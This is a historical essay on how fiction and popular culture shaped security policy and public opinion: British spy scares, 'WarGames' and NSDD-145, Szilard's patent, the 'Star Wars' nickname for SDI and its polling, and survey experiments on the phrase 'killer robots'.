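Historians agree that the "extensive system" did not exist in 1909. According to Moran and Johnson, Gustav Steinhauer, who ran the German navy's spies in Britain, never had more than 20 agents, who were poorly trained and mostly watched rivers and beaches. Morrison, drawing on the historian Thomas Boghardt's work in German records, adds that hardly any Germans living in Britain would agree to spy, so Steinhauer had to recruit criminals. According to *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, Boghardt counted 129 German agents sent to Britain, but this figure seems to cover the whole of the First World War.

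There were some real spies, however. Andrew writes in *The establishment of the Secret Service Bureau*, a page written for MI5's website, that most of the spies who alarmed the government were imaginary, but that Kell later uncovered a real network working for German naval intelligence. Andrew considers the network a significant threat because Britain and Germany were in a naval arms race. Hiley's *Spying for the Kaiser* also describes a group of agents at work before the war. The subcommittee's recommendation was a reasonable precaution, even though its evidence was very bad.

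In 1915 Le Queux claimed that the bureau was created because of "the evidence I was able to lay before the government." The file does contain evidence he supplied, while no one can show the same for Heinlein. But Edmonds had been collecting cases for more than a year before *Spies of the Kaiser* appeared, and the army and navy had their own reasons for wanting a bureau. Without Le Queux, Britain would probably still have created something like MI6 before 1914. The domestic half might well have come later, since it depended much more on public alarm.

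### The experts behind "WarGames"

In "WarGames," a teenager looking for computer games dials into a computer at NORAD, the air defense command that Reagan had visited in 1979, and almost starts a nuclear war. Screenwriters Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes did most of their research around 1979. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls consulting Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military. Ware told him that the supposed isolation of NORAD's computers was "a load of malarkey," because people left a way in so they could work from home on weekends.

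Other details came from David Scott Lewis, a young hacker who used his computer to dial telephone numbers at random until another computer answered. General James Hartinger, the commander of NORAD, also told the writers that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people "out of the loop" to speed up decisions. He was pleased that they would argue against this in their film.

Ware had been worried about computer networks since 1967. *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, explains his reasoning, which was that a network is only as secure as its weakest part, so an intruder who got into an unprotected computer might reach military secrets stored elsewhere on it. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine, says that the Defense Department ignored Ware for years until the film brought his warning to the president's attention.

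That overstates the neglect. The Pentagon set up a Computer Security Center in 1981 as part of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. *Computer Security Within NSA*, a memo by the agency's director, mentions the center's founding (Faurer 1983). The intelligence agencies were also rewriting their computer security rule. The DCI Computer Security Subcommittee (1983), which advised the director of central intelligence, discussed the latest draft at a meeting before June 21 and considered how to include telecommunications. That draft followed earlier discussions and agreements, so the rewrite almost certainly began before the film opened on June 3.

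### From Camp David to the directive

Lasker's parents had often hosted the Reagans for dinner when he was a child, and he arranged with Nancy Reagan's office for the president to see the film. Reagan watched it at Camp David on June 4, 1983. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, remembers that Mrs. Reagan broke the silence afterward by asking, "Could that really happen?"

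The rest of the story comes mainly from the journalist Fred Kaplan. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, argues that the film directly influenced government policy on cyberattacks and surveillance. According to his book *Dark Territory*, as quoted in MEL Magazine, Reagan was meeting with members of Congress and senior advisers on June 8 when he put down his notes and recounted the plot. He asked General John Vessey, who had brought him the chiefs' advice on missile defense that February, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked at the NSA. A week later Vessey told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think."

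Kaplan writes that Reagan's question led to a series of memos, studies and working groups, and after 15 months to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). A CIA routing sheet of September 7, 1983, partly confirms this. It accompanies an early version of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the sheet, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, less than twelve weeks after Reagan asked his question, to consider an NSA draft. The CIA official who wrote the note considered the addition of computers a significant change.

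The sheet does not mention the film, Reagan's question, Vessey or Latham. It describes the work as the revision of an old policy. The NSA already had a computer security center, so it had its own reasons to add computers to the policy. The dates fit Kaplan's account well, but they would also fit a routine update.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Ware warns about networked computers | BRG |
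| 1981 | Pentagon founds the Computer Security Center | Faurer |
| June 4, 1983 | Reagan sees "WarGames" | MEL Magazine, from Weinberg, who was there |
| June 8, 1983 | Reagan questions Vessey | MEL Magazine, from Kaplan |
| About June 15, 1983 | Vessey replies | MEL Magazine, from Kaplan |
| August 29, 1983 | Group meets to rewrite the 1977 directive | Routing sheet with the first White House draft |
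| September 17, 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 | White House text |

The evidence for the two most important links, Reagan's question and Vessey's reply, depends on Kaplan, who drew on interviews. MEL Magazine and BRG repeat his version, so they don't add independent support. Weinberg partly supports Kaplan, agreeing that Reagan brought up the film with a group of congressmen. But Weinberg says that Reagan watched films to be entertained, and denies that the films changed his policies toward the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons.

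### What NSDD-145 ordered

The signed directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), begins by warning that computers and telecommunications are "highly susceptible to interception" and unauthorized access. It says that foreign nations already used the technology for such intrusions extensively and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. It does not discuss teenagers or accidental nuclear war.

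The directive set different rules for three kinds of information. Agencies had to secure any system that handled classified information. They had to protect sensitive but unclassified government information in proportion to the threat and the possible damage to national security. The government was to encourage, advise and sometimes help private companies, but the directive did not require them to do anything.

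It also created a steering group of cabinet officials under the president's national security adviser, and a larger committee to write detailed policies. The defense secretary became responsible for carrying out the policies, and the director of the NSA became "National Manager." In that role he could examine government systems for weaknesses, approve security standards and review agencies' security budgets every year. The committee's chairman would be the assistant secretary of defense for command, control, communications and intelligence, the post Latham held.

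Earlier drafts of the directive would have gone further than the signed version. One of the later drafts, the White House's undated *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, covered information whose loss could harm the "rights of US persons" as well as the national interest, and it let the steering group approve budgets. CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* questioned whether a military agency should be pursuing such goals and called for the attorney general to look into it. A companion CIA paper objected that the budget provision would weaken agency heads' control over their own priorities. The signed version added the attorney general to the steering group, limited the group to making budget recommendations, and dropped the phrase about the rights of US persons. These changes closely fit the CIA's objections, which had nothing to do with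 the plot of "WarGames," though other agencies may have raised the same objections.

### The objection to the NSA and the later laws

The NSA mainly spied on foreigners, and some members of Congress did not want it supervising civilian computers. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, led the opposition. Kaplan writes that if Latham's language had stood, the NSA would have watched over the security of every computer in America, including personal ones. The signed text doesn't support this, because it only offered companies help. But it did give the NSA authority over civilian agencies, and an agency whose job is to find weaknesses in other people's systems may be tempted to keep some of them secret.

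Some watchdogs were hostile to the directive, but GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony by Congress's auditors, called it a positive step and broadly consistent with a House subcommittee's recommendations. The subcommittee had published a report on computer security in April 1984, five months before Reagan signed the directive, so Congress was also working on the problem.

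The quarrel grew when the government tried to apply the directive. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) set rules for unclassified information in federal computers. Brooks's side answered with a bill, H.R. 145. According to GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose. The two differed mainly over who should be in charge. The resulting act made a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, responsible for standards on unclassified federal systems. The president signed a revised version of the directive on July 5, 1990, according to the National Security Council (1992).

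The directive's policy committee, NTISSC, did form, contrary to MEL Magazine's claim that privacy concerns prevented it. NTISSC's 1987 guidance on office computers, *NTISSAM COMPUSEC/1-87*, gives the address of the committee's executive secretary at NSA headquarters.

The film had a more visible effect on criminal law. In 1984 Congress passed the first federal provisions against hacking as part of a larger crime bill. According to Bankston, committees watched clips from "WarGames" at important hearings, and someone described the film as a realistic picture of the threat. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 expanded these provisions and remains the main federal law on hacking. The film had a strong enabling effect, since it showed members of Congress who had never used a computer what the bills were meant to stop. Bankston is less reliable on causes, because in the same interview he repeats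 the claim that Niven and Pournelle directly inspired Reagan's missile defense plan.

### Szilard's patent and Clinton's thriller

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* by 1932, applied for a British patent in 1934 on the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one atom cause other atoms to release more. He wanted to keep the patent secret. In *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts*, a 1978 collection of his recollections and letters, he said that he understood what a chain reaction would mean: "I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells." He offered the patent to the War Office, which saw no need for secrecy, and then to the Admiralty, which accepted it in 1936. His recollection alone would be weak evidence, but the collection also includes a letter from March 1934 in which he sent an industrialist some pages from the novel. The letter is about the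 industrial uses of atomic energy rather than secrecy, but it shows that he had the book in mind while he was working on the patent. The novel probably influenced his wish for secrecy. The Admiralty acted on his request, and there is no sign that its officials cared about Wells.

Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event* (1997) is a thriller about an attack on New York with a genetically engineered virus. The *New York Times* reported in April 1998 that the book had so alarmed President Clinton that he asked intelligence experts whether its plot was credible. In May he signed new directives on terrorism and on protecting critical infrastructure, and announced a stockpile of medicines and vaccines against biological attack. The report appeared before those decisions, so the connection is not a later invention to explain them. But before the novel appeared, a Japanese cult had released nerve gas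 in the Tokyo subway in 1995, Clinton had signed an earlier directive on terrorism that June, and in 1996 Congress had paid to train American cities to respond to such attacks. The novel prompted Clinton to question the intelligence agencies and may have made him more impatient for an answer. It is much less likely to have led to the stockpile, which public health experts were recommending to him that spring.

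### The four cases on the five tests

| Test | Le Queux and the 1909 bureau | "WarGames" and NSDD-145 | Wells and Szilard's patent | *The Cobra Event* and Clinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the decision-maker | Yes, through Edmonds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Came before the decision | Yes, but after the War Office began asking for new powers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but after the first directive on terrorism |
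| Offered something new | Five cases and a good deal of public alarm | To Reagan, but not to the NSA | Probably, a picture of atomic war | Very little |
| Left a document showing the link | Yes, the list of cases | None found | A letter from 1934, though not about secrecy | A newspaper report from the time |
| Changed the outcome | Probably, for the domestic half | Possibly, the timing | Probably, for Szilard's own choice | Possibly, the urgency |

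The third test is harder to apply here than to the Council because the answer depends on whose knowledge counts. In 1983, Ware and the NSA knew that outsiders could break into military computers, but Reagan apparently did not. A film can still matter if a president learns from it what his own experts already know but have been unable to bring to his attention. In 1909, the specialists were wrong about the spies, and Le Queux's stories helped their mistaken belief reach the cabinet.

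The most useful missing document on "WarGames" would be the one that led de Graffenreid to convene his group in August 1983. If it mentioned Reagan's question to Vessey, Kaplan's account would no longer depend on people's memories. The film could have done little more than help get computers into the new directive if the document dated from before June 4.

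## How the name "Star Wars" affected the missile defense debate

Senator Edward Kennedy responded to Reagan's speech of March 23, 1983, by attacking its "reckless Star Wars schemes." Eight other members of Congress used the name on the record the next day. Thomas Downey, a Democrat from New York, said the only thing the president had left out was that the Evil Empire was about to launch the Death Star. At a White House briefing, a reporter played the film's theme music on a tape recorder.

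The comparison to Star Wars was easy to make. The press had linked the film to laser weapons since the late 1970s, and the third film in the series was due in May. Two weeks before the missile defense speech, Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire." His speechwriters had not meant to refer to the film, but commentators called that earlier address the "Darth Vader" speech. The government also had no name of its own for the program until January 1984, when it began calling it the Strategic Defense Initiative.

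Stimmer, a political scientist at Oxford, made the most systematic study of the nickname's effects. She counted its uses in Reagan's public papers, the Congressional Record and three newspapers from 1984 to 1988, and read a sample of 200 articles to see how journalists used it. In fall 2017 she also telephoned two former Reagan officials and three former Democratic congressmen. She found that the name had some enabling effect, because everyone recognized it, and a stronger disabling effect, because it made the plan sound like a fantasy. She added a neutralizing effect, in which people repeat a mocking name so often that it becomes an ordinary label.

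### Who avoided the name

Stimmer searched Reagan's public papers and found 45 results for "Star Wars" and 232 for "strategic defense initiative." In most of the 45, Reagan was responding to a question about "Star Wars," and he either answered without using the name or objected to it. In a news conference transcribed by the WPA Film Library, he wished that "whoever coined that expression would take it back again." Any president would use his program's official name more often than his opponents' joke, so Reagan's complaints are better evidence than the count that he thought the joke was hurting him. So is the recollection of Marlin Fitzwater, later his press secretary, that the staff looked for a name that was both serious and catchy, and gave up.

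Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, told Stimmer that he and his colleagues had chosen "Star Wars" because it "heaped ridicule" on the plan and because the word "wars" conveyed danger. Supporters got "very huffy" on the floor and corrected them. But the official name also helped supporters. AuCoin remembered Republican mailings that accused Democrats of opposing the Strategic *Defense* Initiative, with the middle word in italics. Few voters followed the details, he said, and "it was difficult to be against defense."

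In the Senate's budget debate of June 4, 1985, speakers said "SDI" 342 times and "Star Wars" 71 times. Even those who wanted the deepest cuts mostly used the official name. Senators did so partly for convenience, because SDI is a short abbreviation and they were debating a budget item. Stimmer thinks they also avoided the nickname to persuade colleagues, and one of her interviews supports this.

In September 1984 Bob Mrazek, a New York Democrat, asked the House Appropriations Committee to cut the administration's request for SDI from $1.77 billion to $1.09 billion. He needed Republican votes and did not want to seem to be "making fun of it," so he avoided saying "Star Wars." The committee agreed. Mrazek did use another film to make his case to Reagan. Knowing that Reagan admired General George Patton, he retold a scene from *Patton* and warned against "building a Maginot Line in space," a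 reference to the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940.

Mrazek was recalling his reasons 33 years later, but they make sense for someone short of votes. His success in committee did not last. He had proposed cutting the request by 38 percent, but Congress finally cut it by 19 percent, according to the American Institute of Physics, which counted a slightly larger request for that year.

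A few of SDI's supporters welcomed the nickname. "It's a good movie," said Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had tried to stop the speech. "Besides, the good guys won." James Abrahamson, the program's director, said he hated the phrase but was convinced "the Force is with us." Stimmer knew of only one other supporter who had tried to use the name to help the program. Fitzwater later admired how quickly everyone understood it. In a July 1985 poll that supports his view, 79 percent of respondents had heard of "Star Wars," while only 37 percent had heard a great deal or a fair amount about the "Strategic Defense Initiative or SDI."

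### How the joke wore off

The *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* each ran about as many articles with only the nickname as with only the full official name. The *New York Times* ran 1,246 with only the nickname and 366 with only the official name. Stimmer suggests that the *Times* may have been more critical of the program. Its writers may also have preferred a shorter name.

To find out whether journalists were mocking the program, she drew 200 articles at random from the *Times* and the *Journal*. Fourteen had nothing to do with missile defense. Of the other 186, 162 used "Star Wars" as the program's name, 22 used it to criticize, and two used it to praise. Ten of the 22 critical articles date from 1984, an election year, when the *Times* often quoted the program's opponents. The Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, called "Star Wars" a "fairy tale." In late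 1987, a *Los Angeles Times* story, *Soviets Researching Space Defenses, Gorbachev Says*, noted without mockery that the American program was "colloquially known" as "Star Wars."

Stimmer compares this with the name "big bang." The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a rival theory, coined the term in a radio broadcast. Scientists disliked it because it suggested an explosion and sounded undignified. The public used it anyway, and it became the theory's usual name once the evidence improved. In 1993 the magazine *Sky and Telescope* looked for a replacement and received 13,099 suggestions, none of which caught on.

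The newspaper sample begins in January 1984, so it leaves out the first nine months, when the joke was new. It also records how journalists used the name, not what readers thought of it. A reporter could write "Star Wars" without meaning to mock the program and still remind readers of the film. The joke also survived among specialists, though Stimmer's contrast between public and expert language might suggest otherwise. *The President's Strategic Defense Initiative* (Caldwell, 1985), a literature review written for an executive seminar, opened with the humorist Art Buchwald's remark that everyone could discuss "Star Wars" with authority because nobody, including the people in charge, knew what it was.

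### Reagan's 30 percent and 90 percent

In an interview on October 31, 1985, before Reagan's first summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet journalists told him that Americans in a new *Washington Post* and ABC poll had preferred arms reductions to space weapons by 74 percent to 20. Reagan replied that the result came from a misconception caused by the name "Star Wars" (Reagan Library, 1985). He said that in another recent poll, only about 30 percent had favored "Star Wars," but over 90 percent had favored a shield that killed nobody and might let everyone get rid of nuclear weapons.

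Reagan was probably thinking of a survey of 1,005 Americans that the Republican pollster Arthur Finkelstein had conducted that February. *A Proposal to Promote the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a brochure from a lobbying group called the Strategic Defense Initiative Coalition, gives the results, and there is a copy in Reagan's presidential files. Finkelstein asked, "Do you favor or oppose 'Star Wars'?" and told people to say so if they didn't know. Thirty-eight percent were in favor, 37 percent were opposed, and 25 percent did not know or would not answer. If Reagan meant this poll, he counted the undecided as opponents, which made a nearly even split look like a defeat.

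Finkelstein also asked whether people wanted the government to "defend Americans against Soviet missiles." Ninety percent said yes and 5 percent said no. The question did not mention a shield, space, cost or the abolition of nuclear weapons. Sixty percent of the same people believed the country already had a defense against nuclear missiles, so they could say yes without wanting anything new.

The question about "Star Wars" was unclear as well. When Finkelstein asked what the words brought to mind, 28 percent named the movie and 15 percent the president's program. Men favored "Star Wars" by 52 to 30 percent and women opposed it by 44 to 25 percent, although nearly equal shares of men and women wanted the government to defend them. These two questions can't show whether the nickname put women off or women had more doubts than men about the program itself.

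Thomas Graham's *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (1986) collects the wording and results of 79 national and state polls on defense against nuclear weapons, 46 of them national polls about Reagan's program. Graham found answers "extremely sensitive to question wording." The public supported the program when a question emphasized defense and rejected it when a question emphasized cost or nuclear weapons. The table compares Finkelstein's question about "Star Wars" with seven from Graham's collection.

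| Date | Pollster | Nickname in question | What else the question mentioned | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1983 | Harris | No | "Spending billions of dollars" on lasers and particle beams | 36% | 58% |
| April 1983 | ABC/*Washington Post* | No | "Defensive weapons" | 54% | 37% |
| April 1983 | CBS/*New York Times* | No | Might be difficult, or "sounds like science fiction" | 67% | 25% |
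| April 1984 | Penn & Schoen | No | Protecting the country from "any incoming missiles" | 75% | 17% |
| February 1985 | Finkelstein | Yes | Nothing | 38% | 37% |
| May 1985 | Sindlinger | Yes | Assumes that it "can be made to work" | 77% | 10% |
| August 1985 | Gallup/*Newsweek* | Yes | Critics say it costs too much and speeds up the arms race | 45% | 47% |
| November 1985 | *Los Angeles Times* | Yes | "Taking all things into consideration" | 58% | 30% |

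In April 1983, support for missile defense ranged from 36 to 67 percent in three polls that did not use the name "Star Wars." The highest figure came from the question that mentioned the charge that the plan was science fiction. In polls that did use the name, support ranged from 38 to 77 percent.

To measure the effect of the name, a pollster would have to ask a random half of respondents about "Star Wars" and the other half about the "Strategic Defense Initiative," in otherwise identical questions. Any difference larger than chance would then come from the name. Finkelstein's two questions differed in almost every word, so the 52-point gap between them can't be the effect of the name. By 1985, even a proper experiment would have been difficult to interpret, because most people had already heard the nickname and could think of it when asked about the official name.

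A wording effect shows that many people had no settled opinion. Graham reports that no more than a quarter of the public was following the debate closely, and that in 1985 only about a third had heard of the treaty that limited missile defenses. People without a settled opinion tend to answer with whatever the question brings to mind. The effect doesn't show that either answer was the true one, though Reagan assumed the favorable one was. It also doesn't show that anyone would have voted differently if the program had been called something else.

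Public support depended heavily on what the system was supposed to do. In September 1985 the polling firm Marttila & Kiley described several possible systems to the same people, calling each one "Star Wars." Eighty-six percent supported a perfect system, 44 percent supported one that would protect missile sites and some cities, and 21 percent supported one that would protect only missiles, key bases and Washington. When the firm presented Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" as a claim about "Star Wars," 33 percent agreed with it.

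Opinion also changed while the wording stayed the same. ABC and the *Washington Post* asked a question that mentioned the nickname and then gave the arguments for and against the program. Approval rose from 41 percent in July 1985 to 48 percent in October and 55 percent in November, the month of the summit. The Soviet journalists took their figures from this survey. The question they cited asked whether it was more important to develop space weapons or to agree to reduce nuclear arms. It did not contain the nickname, although an earlier question did. Many of the people who chose arms reductions must also have approved of the program, so their answer reflected their priorities and not, as Reagan said, a misunderstanding about its name.

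### Novelists and a television film

Isaac Asimov used his reputation as a science fiction writer against SDI. In a fundraising letter for Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobbying group, he wrote that he had worked on both sides of the line between science and science fiction for 47 years and was "terribly afraid" that Reagan did not know where the line was. Gray quotes the letter's description of the president's "love affair with a fantastic scheme." In his newspaper column *Reagan Doesn't See Line Where Science Ends and Fiction Begins*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reports that the letter went to hundreds of thousands of Americans and called SDI a "dangerous delusion," like the Maginot Line.

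The letter relied on the same association as the nickname, but it came from a writer who could claim to know what belonged in fiction. Because it was a fundraising letter, it was probably aimed at people who already distrusted Reagan. Its success would show up more in the group's donations than in public opinion.

Nader also thought futuristic images were helping the program. Television news had turned from the nuclear freeze to what he called "wonderfully graphic" simulations of missiles being destroyed in space. Thriller writers could help too. Vice Admiral William Ramsey, the deputy head of US Space Command, reviewed Tom Clancy's fiction in a naval journal and praised its details about lasers, sensors and the SDI organization. Gray reports that Ramsey wanted the armed services committees to read Clancy before voting on SDI's budget.

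Arthur C. Clarke's testimony to Congress against SDI strained his long friendship with Robert Heinlein. When they met at Larry Niven's house in 1984, according to people who were there, Heinlein angrily told Clarke, who was British and lived in Sri Lanka, that a foreigner had no business advising Americans on their own defense. Their disagreement was about policy and nationality. Both men took space weapons seriously, and neither based his views of them on the film Star Wars.

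"The Day After," a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath, worried the White House more than any novelist did. ABC planned to broadcast it on November 20, 1983. Ground Zero, a group that taught the public about nuclear war, distributed 200,000 viewing guides and encouraged people to watch together. Morton Blackwell, a Reagan aide, reported that colleagues and allies who had seen the film considered it "an extraordinarily effective piece of anti-defense propaganda."

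In a letter and plan dated November 4, Daniel Graham (1983) proposed that his lobbying group, High Frontier, run a two-day "media blitz" to promote missile defense as the answer to the fear that the film would cause. The $510,000 budget included $175,000 for local television advertisements after the film and $50,000 for two one-minute spots during ABC's discussion with Ted Koppel. Most of the rest was for newspaper advertisements, many of them full pages. High Frontier did not have the money, so Graham asked the White House to telephone six wealthy conservatives, including the brewer Joseph Coors, and ask each for $500,000.

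Blackwell forwarded the request the same day and suggested discussing it at a senior staff meeting. The plan does not prove that anyone made the calls or ran the advertisements, but it shows that either side could use a film about nuclear war. The freeze movement hoped the film would persuade viewers that the country should stop building weapons, while Graham hoped it would lead them to support missile defense.

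It is hard to tell whether the film changed opinion about missile defense. ABC and the *Washington Post* asked the same question, without the nickname, in April 1983 and January 1985. Support fell from 54 to 49 percent, and opposition rose from 37 to 44 percent. But a presidential election and nearly two years of argument among scientists between the two polls could also have contributed to the change.

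### Did ridicule cost the program money?

The nickname changed how people talked about the program. It made Reagan defensive, gave his staff a reason to look for another name, and led at least one opponent to choose his words carefully. There is much less evidence that it changed the budget. Stimmer found that newspapers discussed the program most in 1985, the year Congress nearly doubled its funding. She attributes the increase partly to the Soviet Union's return to arms talks, which made SDI look useful.

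Congress might have approved still more money if nobody had made fun of the program. Reagan requested $3.7 billion for fiscal year 1986. In June 1985 the Senate voted four times against cutting the research budget below $3 billion, though its Armed Services Committee had already cut $800 million from the request. On June 20 the House rejected Reagan's full request by 315 votes to 104, with 83 Republicans voting no. It also rejected a cut to $954 million, by 320 votes to 102, and settled on $2.5 billion. Most members wanted to pay for the research, though not as much as Reagan had asked, which suggests that they took the program seriously.

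The Strategic Defense Initiative Coalition listed the press's use of "Star Wars" among the program's problems. But its brochure also reprinted a *Los Angeles Times* article in which senators gave other reasons for the loss of support. Barry Goldwater, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said senators did not trust the program. Sam Nunn, the committee's senior Democrat, who supported SDI, blamed Reagan for promising that it would abolish nuclear weapons. He also suspected that officials were using research contracts to "buy intellectual support." John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, pointed out that Caspar Weinberger had promised a "thoroughly reliable and total" defense while Abrahamson was saying that a perfect defense was unrealistic.

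None of the three blamed the nickname. The name could still have made their doubts easier to express, and politicians may not like to admit that a joke influenced them. But Mondale called the program a fairy tale and gained little from it. After his second debate with Reagan in October 1984, a Harris poll found that viewers considered Reagan more convincing on "Star Wars" by 57 percent to 23. That was a much wider margin than his lead of 47 to 37 for the debate as a whole.

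Other weapons lost support without a nickname from science fiction. Nunn compared SDI's prospects with those of the MX missile, whose deployment the Senate had just voted to cut in half. Safeguard, the missile defense system the government proposed in 1969, is a closer comparison. In Graham's older polls, more people favored than opposed it at first. By July 1969, Americans with more than a college education were turning against it, apparently because scientists had persuaded them it wouldn't work. The wider public followed in January 1971, when pollsters asked about spending more money on it.

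## What experiments and surveys find about fiction and attitudes to technology

The polls on "Star Wars" could not separate the effect of the nickname from that of the rest of the question. Researchers later had a better chance with the phrase "killer robots," which refers to weapons that would choose and attack targets without human intervention. Both sides in the debate over banning these weapons assume that science fiction has affected public opinion. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who described the disabling effect, studied the activists who want a ban and then tested their language on the public.

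### Inside the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, began work in April 2013 under Human Rights Watch's leadership. It wants a treaty banning such weapons before anyone deploys them. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) drew on long interviews with leading activists and her observations at the campaign's main events. She found that science fiction helped the activists get news coverage but also gave their opponents an easy way to dismiss them.

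The disabling effect held back the activists themselves, who worried about ridicule before they had a campaign or had approached any government. Some years earlier, a group of scientists and philosophers, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had asked disarmament organizations for help. Carpenter explained in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers, that the organizations refused because of the hype around the subject. The organizations expected people to call the issue science fiction. When one of them finally published a statement on the weapons, it included a sentence answering that charge in advance.

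Reporters had mentioned "Terminator" and "Battlestar Galactica" in stories about military robots since at least 2007. The coalition expected critics to use such language against it, so it adopted the language itself. "If someone calls you a name you make it your armor," said Marc Garlasco, a veteran disarmament campaigner, borrowing the idea from a character in "Game of Thrones." Apart from its name, the campaign mostly avoided film references. Its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and with diplomats it talked about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control."

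Delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014. According to Carpenter, who was there, no campaigner mentioned "RoboCop" or "The Terminator" in the debate. The speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons. Nils Melzer, an expert from a Geneva research center, opened his slides with a picture from "Terminator 2" and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the technology. The *Wall Street Journal* ran a still from "RoboCop" under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN."

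This is good evidence about who used the imagery in Geneva. It is harder to tell how much coverage the campaign got because of its name. In 2013 Carpenter thought the label seemed to affect coverage, but in 2014 she called it a myth that the name had brought the campaign attention, since the film references came first. The name may still have helped sustain existing interest. She was also defending the campaign against a charge of scaremongering, and activists have a reason to describe their own case as sober.

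### Testing the phrase "killer robots"

In 2013 Carpenter hired the polling firm YouGov to ask 1,000 Americans about these weapons. Half of them read a question about robotic weapons in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots." A second question asked about either a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" or the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots." As she reported on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, the wording made almost no difference to either answer. Overall, 55 percent opposed the weapons and 53 percent supported the campaign, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*

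This kind of experiment could have measured the effect of the name "Star Wars" in 1983. It can rule out a large effect but not a small one. With 500 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of five or six percentage points, so the name could have changed the views of a few people in a hundred without the experiment detecting it.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in 2018. They seem to have used the same survey, so their result on the wording is not an independent test. They also analyzed questions about which popular films and television series people had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving an opinion on the weapons, and half answered them afterward. If a reminder of the films frightened people, the first half should have been more hostile to the weapons. Young and Carpenter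 wrote in Good Authority that they found no significant difference.

The heaviest viewers of science fiction opposed the weapons more than other people did, and their opposition was stronger still if they had answered the film questions first. Having seen "The Terminator" made no significant difference.

The wording result comes from an experiment that randomly assigned people to read "killer robots." The link between heavy science fiction viewing and opposition is a correlation, because people chose what they watched. Heavy viewers may have been younger, more interested in machines or more suspicious of armies to begin with, and people who already fear robots may enjoy films that confirm their fear. The films may have caused the opposition, but the survey can't show that they did.

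The effect of the reminder on heavy viewers falls in between. Question order did not depend on anyone's tastes, so the extra opposition among heavy viewers who saw the film questions first is an experimental result. But it comes from a small part of the sample, and a researcher who checks enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one by chance. If one person in ten counted as a heavy viewer, the comparison would be between two groups of about 50, and a gap of less than about 20 points could easily be chance.

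Young and Carpenter concluded that people fear the weapons themselves, not the campaign's language. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, few cited science fiction, and many more wrote about human judgment, accountability for mistakes and the danger of tyranny. That supports the conclusion, but not very strongly, because people often don't know where their ideas came from. Most of the sample had also been exposed to these films for decades, so the experiment could measure only the effect of one more reminder, not what Americans would think of armed robots if nobody had ever made "The Terminator."

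### Carpenter and Horowitz on the public conscience

The polls matter legally as well as politically because the Martens clause in the Hague Convention refers states to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would violate this clause, and Carpenter's survey seemed to support the argument. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) tested how firm public opposition to these weapons was.

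Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, got a result similar to Carpenter's when he asked people about the weapons without added context. He found that 48 percent opposed them, 38 percent supported them, and the rest were unsure. He told some other people that the weapons would protect American troops, and others that they would work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons appeared more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on the context and that it was "too early" to say that the weapons violate the public conscience.

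On Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz's questions were leading because they presented possible advantages as facts but never mentioned that the robots might malfunction or kill civilians. She also argued that people consult their conscience when they set aside what is useful, so testing how far usefulness can move them doesn't measure conscience. She preferred to ask a neutral question and let people explain their answers. In her survey, supporters mostly wanted to protect American forces, while opponents more often gave moral reasons.

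Horowitz replied that nobody forms an opinion on foreign policy without outside influence. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, he argued, and when the subject becomes important they will hear about it from politicians and activists who frame it to suit themselves. He had left out an unfavorable scenario because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to see whether anything would weaken their opposition. He also pointed out a flaw in her neutral question, which is that a pacifist would say no to an autonomous weapon simply because it is a weapon.

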